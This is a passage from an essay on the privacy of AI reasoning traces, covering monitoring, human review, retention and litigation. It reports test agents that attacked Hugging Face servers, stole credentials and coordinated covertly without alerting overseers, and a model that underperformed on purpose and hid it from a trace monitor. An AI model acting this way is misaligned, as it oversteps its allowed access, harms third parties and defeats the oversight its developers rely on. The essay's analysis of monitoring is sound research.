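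METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The breach began on 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

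In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' reasoning traces recorded intentions that were not obvious from their actions. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts on 12 May, when an agent in training reasoned that it "could communicate by uploading note" and then left a message asking other agents for a missing file. Without the trace, this might have looked like an agent saving a file. During the attack, another agent wrote that using a leaked Hugging Face token was "potentially outside intended scope". Some agents that read the same message board called the activity unethical in their traces and declined to join. Monitors could not rely on the agents to raise the alarm themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did.

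OpenAI already had monitors that read traces, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current system "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman reasonably soften this to "likely". The claim is about OpenAI's system in August, after it had used the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. METR did not check the claim because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

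The incident also does not show how much of the detection would have depended on the reasoning traces. On 27 June, a security tool that does not read reasoning alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" model, which checks tool calls before they go ahead, on some of the recorded runs, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The incident is strong evidence for monitoring agents and acting on alarms, but weaker evidence that reading their reasoning improves detection.

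The traces contributed more clearly to the investigation afterwards. METR used about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning to work out why agents had joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. METR's Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left significant evidence in traces and logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice.

For privacy, the setting of this incident matters as much as its outcome, because the agents were taking a test and had no users whose calendars or inboxes a monitor might have read. OpenAI has since added monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work for customers, and that monitor reads inputs, traces and actions together. In Nissenbaum's terms this is a different information flow, because the data subjects are now customers and the people in their files. An incident in a hacking test can show that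 agents are capable of serious harm, but not how often a monitor would prevent harm by reading personal details such as someone's travel plans.

### The decline in monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the trace what a model is doing or about to do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include what an observer can learn from actions and other evidence.

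When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it disclosed a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's traces. The main reason was that Astra's traces were shorter than Sol's. They were more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence that a monitor needed. Most of the gap closed where the traces were longer, except in two tests. In one of these, on health queries, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace seemed unrelated to the change.

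Monitors that read the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, and monitors that saw only actions did better, so the uplift from reading the reasoning shrank. Part of the action-only monitors' improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Another part came from a test in which both models smuggled out confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully. A future model may hide such figures better.

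Astra can also solve harder problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI measured this with competition mathematics problems, rating each by how long it would take a skilled student. In the results OpenAI published, Astra could solve problems rated at about 31 minutes without a trace, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the result holds, fewer tasks require the model to reason in text, which weakens the more dependable half of Korbak and colleagues' argument.

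The decline was steepest in a case where traces ought to help most. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the traces caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This fits with other tests in which Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its trace. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored but did not tell it to hide anything, the monitor did about as well as when Astra did not know. The finding therefore shows that Astra can hide deliberate errors when told to, not that it usually does. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions.

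Reports from the other leading developers suggest the same, though less strongly. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although its traces remain legible and informative. They also report that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Anthropic consistently reports in its system cards that some reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer, but in its internal tests this has been improving as models become more powerful.

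In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, AISI reported that oversight methods largely worked well for the systems of the time but relied on properties that might not last. The report, summarised in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. The experts disagreed about whether developers would move to models that reason entirely in their internal state, which would leave no readable trace. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had test results from new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

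The trend may be reversible. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, small models sometimes learned to write misleading traces, but adding a training reward for traces that help predict the output largely prevented this. OpenAI is investigating whether it can undo some of the changes in Astra. Neither effort offers much assurance yet about the models people use now.

### What the decline does to the justification

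A provider that reads traces for safety asks the people described in them to accept some exposure in return for better detection. If a trace still contains someone's diagnosis but reveals less about what the agent is doing, that person is just as exposed, but detection improves less. Davies and Bearman, writing about safety, say developers should reconsider how much priority to give to preserving traces if uplift shrinks. The same reasoning applies to whether providers should have permission to read them.

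How far the trade-off has worsened depends on how much personal data the new traces contain, which none of these tests measured. Green and colleagues found that longer reasoning put private values into more traces, so Astra's shorter traces may expose less personal data as well as give monitors less information. The troubling traces are those long enough to restate someone's records but that no longer reveal why the model acted. The two tests in which Astra's longer traces stayed less informative than Sol's suggest that such traces exist.

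Defenders of monitoring can reply that evidence is more valuable when it is scarce. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only by reasoning in text, and told it to work on them secretly during a coding task. A monitor that saw the traces and actions always noticed. Traces may therefore still expose a harmful plan that requires substantial reasoning. Few other methods are ready to replace trace monitoring. OpenAI is studying monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, but AISI judged in May that emerging methods were not yet mature enough to make up for the expected losses. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. On that view, developers should make traces informative again.

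The benefit of reading the traces also depends on how much damage an undetected attack would do. Suppose uplift falls from 20 points to 5, while that damage grows tenfold. If attacks are as frequent as before, reading the traces prevents two and a half times as much damage. This is a serious argument for reading the traces of agents that can find and exploit unknown security flaws.

The argument is much weaker for an assistant that rebooks trips, because the worst it can do with a calendar and an email account has hardly changed. The Hugging Face agents are a reason not to rely too heavily on that distinction, since they started with little more than a package store and ended up inside another company's servers. But they were working on hacking tasks without the usual safeguards. OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions and found that the tendency to compromise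 infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A monitor is therefore much less likely to find that kind of attack in the employee's trace, but the trace will contain the diagnosis whenever the assistant writes it down.

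## The people who read reasoning and what users expect of them

When a monitor flags an agent's reasoning trace, someone usually has to decide whether the alarm is real. In the Florida case, Anthropic's staff read the messages before the company contacted the police. People may also read users' data for other reasons, such as rating the quality of replies or gathering evidence for a lawsuit. An employee who accepts that software scans the trace for signs of danger may still object to a stranger reading about the chemotherapy.

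### Who reads and for what purpose

According to OpenAI's help page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, a limited number of its staff and outside service providers who owe it confidentiality may view a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out only of access for model improvement.

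| Reader | Purpose | What OpenAI's help page provides |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse investigators | To decide whether a flagged case is misuse | Access to "user content", with no opt-out |
| Safety researchers | To study how models behave and fail | Portions of content may go to service providers for "safety purposes" |
| Contractors who rate quality | To improve the model's replies | Access to content unless the user has opted out |
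| The employer that deploys the agent | To run, repair and audit it | Separate handling of business accounts |
| Outside evaluators | To check a provider's safety claims | No separate entry |
| Police, courts and opposing parties | To prevent harm, investigate or prove a case | Staff may open content to handle "legal matters" |

The page lists prompts, responses, images and files as examples of content, but does not mention reasoning traces for any of these readers. OpenAI could argue that a trace is part of the response, since the model writes it while answering. But in its April privacy policy, OpenAI (2026) describes what it may use to improve its services as "Content you provide us", and the employee did not provide the sentence in which the assistant concludes that they have cancer.

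This gap matters in practice because OpenAI already runs a monitor that reads the traces behind GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work. A person reviewing one of its alarms will probably need to read the passage that triggered it, and may learn more than someone who reads only the chat. When Otroshi Shahreza turned reasoning on for Qwen3 8B, the share of final answers that leaked another person's record fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies exposed the record in either the answer or the trace.

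Safety research is hard to place among the four reasons. Studying why agents deceive their users might count as investigating an incident or as improving the model. The category matters to users because the opt-out applies to model improvement but not to incident investigation.

The provider's policy matters less when the reader is an employer. By default, OpenAI does not use content from business accounts to improve its models, but this policy does not restrict the company whose staff use the account. What an employer's administrators can read depends on what the software records and on workplace rules. Many people use chatbots at work, including 601 of the 906 UK adults Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed about their regular chatbot use in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*.

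### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators became a more important group of readers in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

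These terms govern what the evaluators may publish. The employee's concern starts earlier, when an evaluator opens a trace. Giving evaluators access like an employee's does not settle whether that access includes customers' traces. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident largely avoided this problem because those agents had no users. To learn how agents behave in ordinary work, evaluators would need traces of that work. A company can invite evaluators to examine its own conduct, but it needs a further justification for showing them its customers' inboxes.

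### Police, courts and litigants

Police can use a warrant or an emergency request to demand a user's conversations. A company can also report a user without any request, which Cheon and colleagues call proactive referral. The company then decides what is dangerous enough to report. Reporting too readily exposes people who merely confided a dark thought, but failing to report can leave police unaware of a real threat. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account whose owner had used it for conversations about gun violence, and did not notify the police. In February 2026, the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

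Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria for referrals. They grade each partly by whether three sets of US rules agree on it: the federal health privacy rules, the emergency exception for stored communications, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm and a judgment based on facts or good faith, so a company cannot justify a referral without both. Only the California rules require an identifiable target, so a company may make a referral without one under a narrow exception that it has disclosed in advance.

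Three assessors then checked 27 public documents from six US companies against these criteria. None of the companies disclosed which facts would trigger a referral to the police, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. None explained whether its broad data-sharing provisions or its narrower safety notices took precedence.

In the flow that Cheon and colleagues describe, police receive some or all of the conversation and the user's account information. A reasoning trace would also give them the model's guesses about the user. If the trace included speculation that an angry message might be a plan, an investigator might treat that speculation as evidence of intent, although the user never wrote it.

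Lawsuits can give access to people whom users are even less likely to expect as readers. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, has demanded a set of user data from April to September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). In a later statement, OpenAI said the Times had rejected its offer to search a sample for chats that might contain text from the newspaper's articles. The Times would have a legal duty not to make the data public outside the court process. Courts have long compelled people to hand over private papers, so compelling disclosure is within established norms. It is harder to say how many strangers' conversations a copyright case needs, and this account of the dispute comes from OpenAI, which is a party to it.

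### Project Lily

The fullest account of routine human review is the journalist Joseph Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts. It reports that hundreds of contractors for OpenAI read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies. The ratings are meant to improve the replies, and the documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing what they wrote.

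The contractors do not see usernames, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. This flow is quite different from a contractor reading one anonymous question, because someone rating a reply about a cover letter could also learn that the user has been asking about an illness.

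OpenAI first runs the text through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. The company also acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Even if the filter caught every name, a reader who lived nearby could identify someone from an account of chemotherapy, a divorce and a job at the only hospital in a small town.

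Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. The company did not answer before the article appeared, but afterward pointed to a help page. The current page lists outside service providers among those who may read content to improve the models. The training opt-out covers ChatGPT conversations and tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says opting out stops it from training on new conversations, so a user who learned of Project Lily from the news could not use the opt-out to withdraw what they had already written.

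Other providers review conversations on different terms. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models, but only for users who opt in, and that it removes account identifiers before the review. Google states in Gemini that people review some saved chats. In contextual integrity terms, these similar flows have different transmission principles: consent at Anthropic, notice at Google, and notice with a right to refuse at OpenAI.

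Human review of what people say to their devices is older than chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors read people's conversations with Meta's AI, to which users had sent selfies and explicit photos. The article also noted that Apple's contractors had heard sensitive recordings from Siri and that thousands of Amazon workers had reviewed clips from Alexa. Companies therefore have some grounds for calling human review an industry custom. But people mostly learned of it from journalists, and a custom they didn't know about is weak evidence of a norm they share.

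Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations and let third-party companies review those conversations without consent.

### What people told researchers

The most detailed test of users' views is a survey experiment, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 300 US ChatGPT users each rated 30 short scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100, giving 9,000 ratings in total. In each scenario, someone shared the user's conversations. The scenarios randomly varied the recipient, its location, its purpose, the topics of the conversations, and whether the user had consented or been informed. They also stated whether the data was anonymous and whether software had removed identifying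 details.

The average ratings were 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Tran and colleagues report effects on these ratings, not the share of people who accepted each flow. Their estimates can be used to predict ratings for a case with every safeguard: the user had consented in advance, the data was anonymous, and software had removed identifying details. In the table, the recipients all use the data to improve people's experience of AI, and the purposes all concern a hospital.

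| Recipient | Predicted appropriateness | Purpose | Predicted appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big tech company | 42.7 | Studying AI's risks to society | 41.8 |
| University computer scientist | 42.4 | Creating a public research dataset | 41.5 |
| University social scientist | 41.7 | Improving user experience | 41.4 |
| Insurance company | 41.7 | Training future models | 41.0 |
| Charitable foundation | 41.5 | Predicting human behaviour | 40.9 |
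| Hospital | 41.4 | Personalising advertising | 40.7 |
| Government agency | 41.2 | Assessing mental health | 40.4 |
| | | Fighting terrorism | 40.0 |

None of the differences between recipients or purposes was statistically significant, and the estimates are precise enough to make a large difference unlikely. The results give little support to the idea that users welcome safety research more than advertising.

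The safeguards did have significant effects. Ratings fell by 4.2 points when the user did not know about the collection, by 2.0 when identifying details remained and by 1.4 when the data was not anonymous. Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedure than about who receives the data. That comparison is fair, but the effects are small. The predicted rating is 41.4 with all three safeguards and 33.8 without them, both below the middle of the scale, so users seem to object mostly to sharing the conversations at all.

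These results fit poorly with contextual integrity, which holds that the recipient and purpose should matter a great deal. Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may object to every recipient, or that the vignettes lacked the distinctions people care about. Participants may also have stopped weighing every detail while reading 30 similar paragraphs. The vignettes left out the readers who matter most for agents, such as a provider's abuse investigator or a contractor rating replies. Finally, the results reflect preferences, which, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argued, are not the same as norms.

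Later work has sometimes misreported the result. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of whether language models can simulate people's privacy choices, summarises the same survey as showing that ratings vary sharply with the recipient and purpose. This contradicts the original estimates, and a company that relied on it might wrongly conclude that a trusted recipient would win users over.

The survey also asked people to rate, on a 100-point scale, how willing they were to give an assistant access to their data. Willingness to share email in return for more personalised responses averaged 16.6, and willingness to share data on their devices averaged 21.4. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised the figure for email only to 24.7. An agent that rearranges a trip needs this kind of access. People may have become more willing to grant it since early 2025 as agents have become more useful,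 but people who connect an inbox for one task have not agreed to let a reviewer read what the agent concluded from their email.

*CIDER* (2026), a dataset of people's preferences about disclosure, covers agents more directly. Its survey asked 169 participants, 120 of whom had used AI agents, whether they would be comfortable with an AI assistant automatically sending particular messages. Different versions put them in the position of the assistant's user, the person the information was about (the data subject), or the recipient. The separate version for the data subject is an improvement because it covers people such as the parent whose chemotherapy appears in someone else's calendar.

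None of these surveys asked about reasoning traces, so their findings may not apply to them. Tran and colleagues asked about conversations, *CIDER* asked about messages, and Grosse and Ebert asked about what people type into chatbots. Some users might care less about a trace because they did not write it, while others might care more because it can contain conclusions about them that they never disclosed and cannot correct. Researchers could test this with a vignette in which an assistant infers an illness from a user's calendar and leaves it out of its reply, but a contractor later reads the inference to rate the assistant's work. They could vary the reader, the purpose and whether the user knew.

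### The Copenhagen dispute

Users may also fear that a provider will benefit from what they tell its model. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute that October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

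Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than Anthropic had suggested. In September, Anthropic had told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

Two groups can search the same databases and find the same thing, so the similarity does not show that anyone at Anthropic read the Copenhagen team's work. But users cannot check whether anyone did. Anthropic's answer depends on a separation between its role as host of a researcher's conversations and its role as a participant in the same research. Unpublished biology is not personal information, so contextual integrity fits the case only loosely, but the same separation would matter to an employee whose assistant came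 from a company that also sold health insurance. A rule that let the company receive the data without restricting which of its staff could read it would not address the problem.

### Whether accepting the terms settles the norm

Providers can make a strong case that users agreed to human review. People receive a useful service, often for free, and the company says openly that humans may read some conversations. Those who object can opt out or go elsewhere. Review also benefits users, because contractors who mark down flattery may protect people in distress from a chatbot that agrees with everything they write. And many people seem to accept the risk. Tran and colleagues' respondents tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, with an average score of 40 out of 100, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT.

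The survey supports part of this view. Ratings were almost the same whether people had given consent in advance or had only been informed of the collection; the estimated difference of 0.4 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Ratings were lower when people had not been informed. Clear notice may therefore achieve much of what formal consent does.

But "expectation" can mean what people predict or what they think is right, and the argument moves from the first to the second. The respondents predicted that their chats would not stay private and still judged most sharing inappropriate. If a pessimistic prediction were enough to set the norm, a company could gain the right to read more by making its users trust it less.

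Users also have to see the notice. Most of the regular users whom Grosse and Ebert surveyed in 2024 did not know that companies could use their data to train models or that they could opt out. Awareness may have grown since, particularly after Project Lily, but a company has weak grounds for claiming that users accepted a condition most of them do not know about. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On her reading, OpenAI must tell users about the contractors even though it hides usernames from them.

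The argument from terms has two further weaknesses for agents, which can fetch information the user never entered and infer more from it. OpenAI's help page advises users, "Please do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used." Someone typing into a chatbot can follow that advice, but the employee who asked for a new flight entered nothing about health. The assistant fetched the appointment and inferred the illness, and the employee would have had to foresee both steps to keep the information out.

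The other weakness concerns people who never agreed to anything, such as a colleague named in an email. When an employer supplies the assistant, even its user may have had no real choice. Children raise a similar problem. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes a second proposed class action, which alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent. Regulators have also had little occasion to consider reasoning traces. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and other Canadian privacy authorities investigated ChatGPT, but they focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which predate models that write a separate reasoning trace.

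Terms of service are still useful as a record of what a company has promised, and someone who reads more than they allow has clearly done something wrong. But the terms cannot show that the promise was adequate. Thornton and colleagues built a gate that applied its written access policy correctly to all 2,520 test requests, but it would have applied a bad policy just as accurately. Human review of a prompt can be fair if the user typed it, knew that people might read it and could easily refuse. None of those conditions is met when a contractor reads an agent's inference about someone else's illness, even if the customer accepted the terms.

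## Logs, retention and shared transcripts

A contractor can read an agent's inference about someone's illness only if a company has kept it. Retention is how long, and why, a provider or customer stores prompts, reasoning traces and answers. The assistant in the chemotherapy example may need ten minutes to rebook the trip, but its reasoning trace can remain in several places for weeks or years.

### Where traces are stored

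The provider usually has the first copy, because its servers generate the trace and log what goes into and out of the model. The business that deploys the agent may have a second copy in its logging tools, although with a hosted model this is normally a summary and an encrypted reasoning block. Coding agents also save session files on the developer's computer. Some developers upload those files to GitHub or Hugging Face, often so others can reproduce their work. Nobody controls all of these copies, and deleting one leaves the rest in place.

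Tools can create further copies of a user's information. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that Gemini may carry out a task on a remote computer, where it saves files that can include sensitive information from the user's connected apps. Deleting the chat doesn't remove what those apps received from Gemini. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file saved to the user's library remains after the chat that used it is deleted.

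In Nissenbaum's terms, storing a trace sets up flows to recipients not yet identified. The employee let the assistant read the calendar to rebook a trip, and that purpose ends once the trip is rebooked. Anyone who opens the log afterwards has a different purpose, such as fixing a fault, defending a lawsuit or training a model. That person may not have worked for the company when the employee made the request.

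Stored traces can also reveal patterns that no single trace contains. For example, a month of traces can show that someone has treatment every second Tuesday, even if each trace mentions only one appointment. Safety teams want to keep data for much the same reason. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords a prompt hundreds of times until one version gets through. A monitor that discarded each request after checking it would miss both kinds of pattern.

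### What the providers keep

Anthropic and OpenAI keep consumer chats until the user deletes them, then remove them from company systems within 30 days. Google deletes chats automatically after 18 months unless the user picks another period. The exceptions differ more than these basic rules do. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes the exceptions for Claude.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
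|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes a chat | Removed within 30 days | Removed within 30 days | Removed, unless people have reviewed it |
| Longer periods | Up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | As long as security or the law requires; no stated limit for chats already de-identified | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats |

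Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety classifiers' scores for that chat for up to seven. If it keeps both for the maximum time, it will still hold a judgment about the user for five years after deleting the text that could be used to check it.

Only Google's notice mentions reasoning, listing "model thinking steps" among the data it collects. Anthropic's retention pages refer to inputs and outputs, and OpenAI's developer documentation refers to prompts and responses, but either wording could cover reasoning traces.

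People who use agents also have less choice about retention than people who only chat. If a Gemini user turns off the setting that saves activity, Google keeps chats for 72 hours. But the setting must be on for Gemini to carry out tasks with its remote browser and computer, or to connect to Google Workspace, including the user's calendar. An employee who wants a trip rearranged around a calendar therefore has to accept at least three months of retention or remember to delete the chat by hand. While the setting is on, Google may also use the activity to train its models.

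The usual retention period for business customers is 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company will delete inputs and outputs within that time when a business uses Claude through the API, which lets its own software call the model. Products that save conversations, such as Claude for Work, keep them until the customer deletes them. Anthropic can keep flagged chats for two years, as it can for consumers.

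OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it necessary to prevent harm. It separately stores "application state", the data a feature needs to continue a task. Some features, including the service for running agents, can keep this data until the customer deletes it. Google warns that work and school accounts may fall under different terms from its consumer notice.

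An employee whose employer supplies the assistant may be unable to choose how long it keeps their conversations. In ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, the employer's administrators decide this.

### Contracts for zero retention

Some businesses can get a contract under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Hospitals, banks and law firms often need such terms because they have their own duties of confidentiality.

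OpenAI's zero retention policy has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images and keeps any that may show child sexual abuse for a person to check. Its machines may also hold encrypted working data for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. The service for running agents does not qualify for zero retention, so a customer's protection depends partly on which of OpenAI's interfaces its developers chose. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it.

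In June 2026, Anthropic began to require at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, to catch attacks that show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, including the generally available Claude Fable 5.2.

Businesses objected, and OpenAI responded with a different design. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any problem found. In September, Anthropic announced a similar option in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and gave eligible customers zero retention on two Fable models until that option was ready.

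If these designs work, the provider's staff do not need a month of readable logs to look for patterns across requests. None of the announcements includes a figure for how much misuse a 30-day window reveals, so it is hard to judge whether the original requirement was proportionate.

Customers with bargaining power got these terms. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 of them, and with every US bank whose failure would threaten the global financial system. Individual subscribers have no equivalent contract. The June change did not affect consumer plans because Anthropic already kept data from those plans.

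The contracts also protect the business more reliably than its employees. Under Anthropic's new design, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, and its staff review whatever the system flags. If the customer is an employer, colleagues rather than strangers at Anthropic may see an employee's diagnosis.

### The order to preserve deleted chats

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserve the right to keep data longer when the law requires it. In 2025, a legal requirement forced OpenAI to keep chats it had promised to delete.

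The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused in January to make the company keep everything and asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI opposed a blanket order, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not said whether it would set the deleted data aside, so on 13 May Judge Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those deleted at a user's request or to comply with a privacy law.

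In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order to preserve user data. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he accepted that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible, but the ruling meant that someone who had deleted a conversation about an illness lost control of it because of what other users might have done.

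The order covered users of ChatGPT's free, individual paid and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero-retention contract. The court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise users. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve, so their protection didn't depend on the court's decision.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to more than 80 website domains that the publishers had named. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security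 team could open the remaining data, and that it was not handing the data to anyone at that time.

OpenAI has had to hand over other users' conversations in litigation. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld orders that it produce 20 million anonymised chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says it complied, after a process meant to remove or mask personal information. It also says Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in other litigation. In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

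The publishers have a stronger argument than OpenAI's account suggests. They can't prove what ChatGPT reproduced if OpenAI erases the record, and OpenAI had months to propose a narrower solution. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, among other things. A provider that deletes logs on schedule can therefore be accused of destroying evidence, but if it stops, it breaks its promise to people who have no part in the case.

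Neither the May order nor OpenAI's description of it mentions reasoning traces, though the phrase "output log data" could cover them. A person who used an agent that summer and then deleted the session cannot tell from either document whether a record of the agent's reasoning still exists.

### Blocks that customers store but cannot read

A business can also hold traces, as encrypted reasoning blocks. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) explains why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use them.

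Providers hide traces mainly for commercial reasons, because a trace shows how a model reached an answer and is therefore much better training material for a competitor than the answer alone. Hiding it also withholds harmful or sensitive content that the model left out of its reply. The encryption also lets the provider detect changes, so a customer can't steer the model by inserting altered reasoning into a block.

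The provider still gives customers the hidden text to avoid storing it between steps. The customer sends the block back at each step instead, which also makes the design compatible with zero retention. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* proposes, as one remedy, keeping the traces on the provider's servers and giving the customer only a reference number. Customers would then have no blocks to lose, but the provider would hold far more of their data.

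An unreadable record is awkward for the customer to manage. A hospital that builds an agent can search its ordinary logs for a patient's name and remove it, but it cannot check whether a sealed block of reasoning mentions the patient, or redact one line of it. It can only keep or delete the whole block, and if it does the latter in the middle of a task, the model loses its earlier reasoning.

### What public transcripts contained

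The same researchers collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, which contained 315,320 blocks from Claude, GPT and Gemini models. They found a way to read the blocks, then had a language model search the text for personal data and credentials.

It found some in 1,028 blocks (0.3%) and 328 sessions (4.9%). The share of sessions is much higher because an average session had 47 blocks, and one revealing block is enough to expose someone.

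Both rates include benchmark sessions, in which agents handled invented people's details, so they are a poor guide to how often real users expose private information. The blocks from genuine user sessions contained 62 API keys, which give software access to paid or private services, and 33 passwords. They also contained 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses.

Of the 704 items the researchers recovered from genuine sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible chat. The researchers suggest that the model may have drawn these items from its stored memory and put them only in its reasoning, or that users may have removed them from the visible text before publishing. In either case, a careful person could have read all the visible text, found nothing private in it and still published private information.

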